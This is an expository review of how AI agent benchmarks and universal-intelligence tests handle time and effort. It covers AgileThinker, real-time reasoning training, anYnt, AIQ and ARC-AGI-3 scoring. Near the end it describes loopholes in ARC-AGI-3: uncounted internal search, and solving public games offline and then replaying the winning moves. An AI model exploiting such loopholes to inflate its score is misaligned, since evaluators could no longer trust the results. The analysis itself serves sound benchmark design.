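Wen and colleagues compared several designs, mainly three built on two DeepSeek models. The reactive agent uses V3, which answers without extended reasoning, to choose one action per step. The planning agent uses R1, which may reason across several steps before it produces a sequence of actions. AgileThinker runs both. R1 plans continuously, and towards the end of each step V3 reads the unfinished reasoning and picks an action. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, calculated from the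 results for each game. Each game result is itself an average of 32 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1 for the worst and best results observed:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent scores twice as high as the reactive agent at 16,000 tokens per step, but less than a third as high at 8,000. In Snake, the reactive agent still leads at 16,000, by 0.48 to 0.40. The step length at which planning starts to outperform reacting therefore depends on the game.

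The reactive agent's score stays the same because it never uses more than 4,000 tokens per action. At 32,000 tokens per step, it could choose at least eight actions, but the game accepts only one. A random agent would face the same limit of 100 actions per game. Wen and colleagues didn't test one, but they did vary the difficulty. Answering quickly was enough only in the easy games. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

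Running two models in parallel explains little of AgileThinker's lead. When the models had to share the throughput of one, its average score at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. Wen and colleagues' own results include exceptions to their claim that AgileThinker consistently outperforms the other designs. The planning agent is slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens per step. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent averages 0.42 and AgileThinker 0.39.

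They also checked whether tokens were a fair substitute for time. Generating a token took about 0.047 seconds, so each step in the main experiment was equivalent to between 3 and 25 minutes. In a test that measured actual time, with six minutes per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.74, the reactive agent 0.39 and the planning agent 0.05, similar to the earlier results.

The games put time pressure on these particular models, but a human player would hardly notice it, since the snake moves only one square every six minutes. Wen and colleagues intend the games for comparing designs built on the same model, and warn that comparisons between models may be unfair because models differ in their tokens and architectures.

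Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, used much shorter steps, from 400 tokens down to 50. Even their most lenient setting allows only a tenth of the tokens in Wen and colleagues' strictest one. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways. One version learned in games that wait. Another learned with its reasoning cut off at the number of tokens in a step. The last learned in games that keep moving, first slowly and then faster, and saw new positions while it was still reasoning. The table gives the share of games each version won in a Frogger task that wasn't part of its training, in which a frog has to cross a road and return:

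| Tokens per step | Trained in waiting games | Trained with a cut-off | Trained in moving games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

Schneider and colleagues also recorded why each game was lost. The version trained in waiting games lost only when a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, never through a wrong move. The version with a cut-off always acted in time and lost only through wrong moves. At 50 tokens per step, the version trained in moving games lost 19.0 per cent of its games through inaction and 11.7 per cent through wrong moves. Such a record helps to tell slow agents from unintelligent ones with a single test, whereas Hernández-Orallo and Dowe needed a second, untimed test.

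A version that gave actions without reasoning responded almost instantly. Its reward hardly depended on step length, but was low overall and fell by 28 per cent on tasks it wasn't trained on.

Schneider and colleagues note that a game with long enough steps in effect waits for the agent, so they chose step lengths that forced every method to trade reasoning against acting. Their training also relies on controlling the clock, starting at 1,600 tokens per step and gradually shortening the steps, which they acknowledge is impossible in the physical world.

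## How tests that have been run treated time and effort

In 2011, two groups of researchers built and ran tests based on universal intelligence. Both gave every agent the same number of interactions and ignored how long it took, so an agent's speed did not affect its score. ARC-AGI-3, a more recent benchmark of puzzle games, instead penalizes agents for each action.

### Twenty people and Q-learning

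The anYnt project, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011, aimed to build a practical intelligence test for people, animals and machines. It was based on the theory of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, but its first experiments used a simpler version without a clock. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave this version to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation.

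The test has seven exercises. In each, the agent moves between cells with randomly generated connections. Two characters called Good and Evil repeat the same fixed sequence of moves from different starting cells. Good leaves a positive reward wherever it goes, and Evil leaves a negative one. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to work out which symbol to follow. The symmetry between Good and Evil makes the environments balanced, so a random agent's expected total reward is zero.

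The first exercise has 3 cells and allows 20 interactions. Each further exercise adds one cell and ten interactions, up to 9 cells and 80 interactions. The seven exercises allow 350 interactions in total, which take a person about 23 minutes at the researchers' estimate of four seconds each.

The score is the average reward per interaction, and the article states that "speed is not considered". *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera's 2011 master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that participants were told this in the instructions and warned that acting fast would generally bring poor results. The participants averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

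The result would have been very different if the test had scored total reward over a fixed time. At four seconds per action, a person earns a reward of about 0.06 per second. If Q-learning took a millisecond per action (an invented figure), it would earn 259 per second, over 4,000 times as much. Total reward over 20 minutes would therefore have measured little except speed.

The test also did not count the effort of preparing Q-learning. To choose its two main settings, the researchers tried 400 combinations, running each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 interactions. A person would need about 500 years to complete those four billion interactions at four seconds each. The people tested had decades of general experience but had never seen this game.

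Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They mainly blamed the choice of environments, which gave too little weight to social skills and to building on earlier knowledge. In a later paper, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, they add that the environments were simple enough for Q-learning to represent in its table. Legg and Veness suspect in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the test's patterns were essentially random, which suits algorithms better than people.

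The number of interactions and how they were used may also have affected the results. According to Insa Cabrera, most participants said they had not understood how Good and Evil worked until about halfway through the test, and had mostly moved at random until then. Those early moves counted towards their averages, but the practice phase that Schaul and colleagues propose would have excluded them. Allowing more interactions might instead have favoured Q-learning, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues expected to keep improving because it learns slowly.

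### Ten thousand interactions instead of 350

In a second experiment, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, gave Q-learning 10,000 interactions per environment. They compared it with a random agent, a follower and an "oracle". The follower moves to Good's cell if it is next to it, and otherwise moves at random while trying to avoid Evil. The oracle can foresee where Good will go next. In an example with eight cells, their average rewards settled near these values:

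| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Follower | 0.5 |
| Q-learning | 0.625 |
| Oracle | 0.83 |

All four averages fluctuated widely at first, so a test that stopped early could have ranked the agents by luck. Q-learning overtook the follower only after learning for a long time. The same happened on average over 100 environments with 3 cells and 100 with 9 cells, and learning took longer with more cells. The ranking of these two agents therefore depends on the number of interactions, just as rankings under a time limit can depend on T. A person would need about 11 hours for 10,000 interactions, so the researchers could hardly have given people that many.

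Q-learning also earned less reward in more complex environments, while complexity hardly affected the other three agents. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing a written description of each environment and multiplying the compressed length by the length of Good and Evil's sequence. Unlike Levin complexity, this estimate doesn't include the environment's computation time. The score doesn't include the agent's computation time either.

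The random agent in this experiment had the same 10,000 interactions as the others, so it was not hyperactive. A faster random agent would have had the same expected score of zero. Stopping while its average was positive wouldn't have helped either, because an agent can stay in its cell, but every turn it spends there still counts in the average.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that an anytime version of the test would let them compare algorithms with efficiency as an important factor. The prototype they described in 2012 was still not anytime, although they were developing new versions. These experiments therefore support the claim that balanced rewards give a random agent a score near zero, but don't test whether the anytime version handles differences in speed fairly.

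### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula for Υ. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) replaces the infinite sum over environments with a random sample of programs. They generate each program bit by bit until it ends, so a program of l bits appears with probability 2^(−l). Short programs therefore dominate without further weighting, and the test doesn't require finding the shortest description of each environment, which can take a lot of computation. Legg and Veness note that calculating the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's letter-series test, required running more than two trillion programs.

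The programs use BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random symbols. In each interaction, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. The tester discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps for any interaction. About 90 per cent of the programs stay within this limit.

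The limit of 1,000 computation steps per interaction leaves an environment's weight unchanged up to that point and removes it beyond, whereas Levin complexity lowers the weight gradually as running time grows. The limit is simple and makes the amount of computation in a test predictable, since an episode of 100,000 interactions can take at most 100 million steps of environment computation. The cut-off is arbitrary, but Legg and Veness found no measurable effect when they raised it.

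The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are negated. Every environment therefore has an equally likely counterpart with opposite rewards, so a random agent's expected score is zero. All episodes in a given test have the same length, and the score is based on the total reward. Legg and Veness considered giving later rewards less weight, but rejected this as inefficient because an agent has usually learned the most by the end.

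They compared six kinds of agent. In episodes of 100,000 interactions, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which ignores its observations and usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far.
3. Q(0), a simple version of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a version that also gives earlier actions credit for a reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
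6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures.

All the learning agents scored lower in shorter episodes. MC-AIXI also lost its lead, while the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness explain that MC-AIXI's complex world model learns slowly but is the most powerful in the end. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short episodes, but failed.

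The researchers also varied how many futures MC-AIXI simulated before each action. More simulations consistently raised its score, and the test made no deduction for the extra computation. AIQ therefore fixes the number of interactions but, like Υ, does not penalize thinking time. In the main comparison, the researchers ran 10,000 samples for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation for that many.

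Freq is the agent to worry about in a timed version of AIQ. It does better than chance, needs hardly any computation and ignores everything it observes, much like the "very fast but dull" agents that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn about. If every agent had an hour and the tester added up the rewards, Freq might well finish first. Legg and Veness tested a random agent, but they gave it the same number of interactions as the other agents, so extra speed could not have changed its score.

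### How ARC-AGI-3 charges for actions

ARC-AGI-3 uses the first strategy, a resource-weighted score, with actions as the resource. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that data, time, computation and risk are also resources, and calls its use of a single measure an "opinionated decision". An agent that takes fewer actions uses less data and is exposed to less danger, but it does not necessarily use less computation.

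The score for each level compares the system with a person. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation ranks those who complete a level by how many actions they used. The baseline is the person in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. If this person needed 10 actions, a system scores as follows:

| System's actions | Ratio to the human | Level score |
|---|---|---|
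| 9 | 1.11 | 115% (capped) |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Level not completed | | 0% |

The ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio of human to system actions because it considers 50 per cent too generous for a system that uses twice as many actions as a person. Squaring also makes the choice of baseline matter more. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's action count. If that player needed 8 actions, a system that used 20 would have scored 16 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent it would score against a baseline of 10.

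Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last contributes 5/15. A system can't score more on a game than the weighted share of levels it has completed, but efficiency can outweigh completion. A system that matches the human's number of actions on the first three levels and then stops scores 40 per cent, whereas one that completes all five with twice the human's actions scores 25 per cent.

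It is unclear whether the cap on a level applies before or after the ratio is squared. The foundation's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 132 per cent. Its text limits the level score itself to 115 per cent, as does the formula in Banwait (2026), *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. The difference matters when a good result on one level makes up for a worse one on another. A system that reaches the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game can still get full marks if it uses up to about 1.2 times as many actions as the human on the last level with a 115 per cent cap, or nearly 1.7 times as many with a 132 per cent cap.

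The foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a system that slow could earn at most 4 per cent for the level. This is true of the level itself, but players have to complete levels in order, so a system that runs out of actions on the first one also loses the chance to do well on the rest.

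### A fast random player

Speed doesn't help a hyperactive agent in ARC-AGI-3, but persistence could if a late success were worth much. Suppose, generously, that each random action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a level that took the human 10 actions. The table gives the agent's expected score on this level with the squared ratio and with a plain ratio, both capped at 115 per cent:

| Actions allowed | Squared ratio | Plain ratio |
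|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19% | 0.27% |
| Unlimited | 0.21% | 0.74% |

Unlimited attempts raise a random agent's expected score by only about a tenth under the squared ratio, whereas they would nearly triple it under a plain ratio. This is because squaring makes the credit for a success shrink much faster than the chance of success grows. The weighting is also bounded, so a competent agent that completes the level in 50 actions scores far more than a random agent can expect to, however fast it acts.

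The foundation also removes games that random play can beat. It checks that random actions complete no level within 50,000 steps, and no level after the first within a million steps. Its game engine was built to run at least 1,000 frames per second, so if each action takes one frame, a million actions take about 17 minutes. Of the tests in this section, this check is the closest to a trial of the hyperactive agent, but the foundation uses it to screen games and doesn't report a score for random play.

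A separate analysis estimates how often random play succeeds. The foundation's limit is 1 success in 10,000, but it tolerates lucky successes on first levels, which serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 exactly 1 time in 355. With five levels, full credit for every such win would add only about 0.02 per cent to the game's expected score.

Luck could matter more if an agent could submit the best of many runs at a game. In its preview of the benchmark, ARC Prize compared only the first runs of people and AI systems, to measure learning instead of memory. Results on the public games don't always follow this rule. Banwait reports that a system called Sarbloh averaged 59.4 per cent in a single pass through the 25 public games, but 72.5 per cent when taking its best score on each game over several runs. Some of these runs used different settings, so luck may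 not explain the whole difference.

### Effort that the action count misses

An agent can also make many attempts that are not counted. ARC Prize does not count reasoning, tool calls or internal retries, so an agent that has worked out the rules of a game can simulate thousands of moves in its own model, as MC-AIXI does, and then play only the best sequence.

Banwait gives an example from the first level of ls20, which takes a person about 10 actions. The same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played it with different kinds of help:

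- With the screen as a grid of numbers, it used between 200 and 300 actions and failed.
- With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions.
- With a picture and a description of the layout, it needed 12.
- When it could also write and run search programs, it needed 6.

Cutting the number of actions from 12 to 6 raises the level score from 69 per cent to the maximum of 115 per cent, and the scoring rule does not penalize the search that made this possible. Each result comes from a single trial, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. Most of the improvement came from the picture, which suggests that the model's main difficulty was interpreting visual input.

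In the public games, a program can search at random without using any actions that count towards its score. ARC Prize offers software that runs these games on a user's own computer at more than 2,000 frames per second, so a random program could play a level there until it won, then repeat the winning moves in the scored run. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't report public-game scores on its official leaderboard, and has released a program that gets 100 per cent by replaying human solutions. In the private games, an agent has no copy to practise on and must use counted actions to learn the rules.

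There are some limits on time too. ARC Prize closes a run's scorecard after 24 hours, so a system can't think for a week before each move. The Kaggle competition is stricter. According to Banwait, each entry has nine hours to play the whole set of hidden games, on one graphics processor and without internet access. The competition therefore combines both strategies by weighting the score by actions within a fixed time budget. A system that thinks longer may need fewer actions per level, but it may not reach the later games. A fast random agent would finish hours early but score almost nothing.

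The published results don't show how much the nine-hour limit lowers scores. Sarbloh scored 16.53 on the hidden games, while several systems with no time limit are reported to score between 95 and 100 on the public ones. But the public games are easier, and those systems use different models and were scored by their own developers. Measuring the effect of time would require running the same system on the same games with several different limits.
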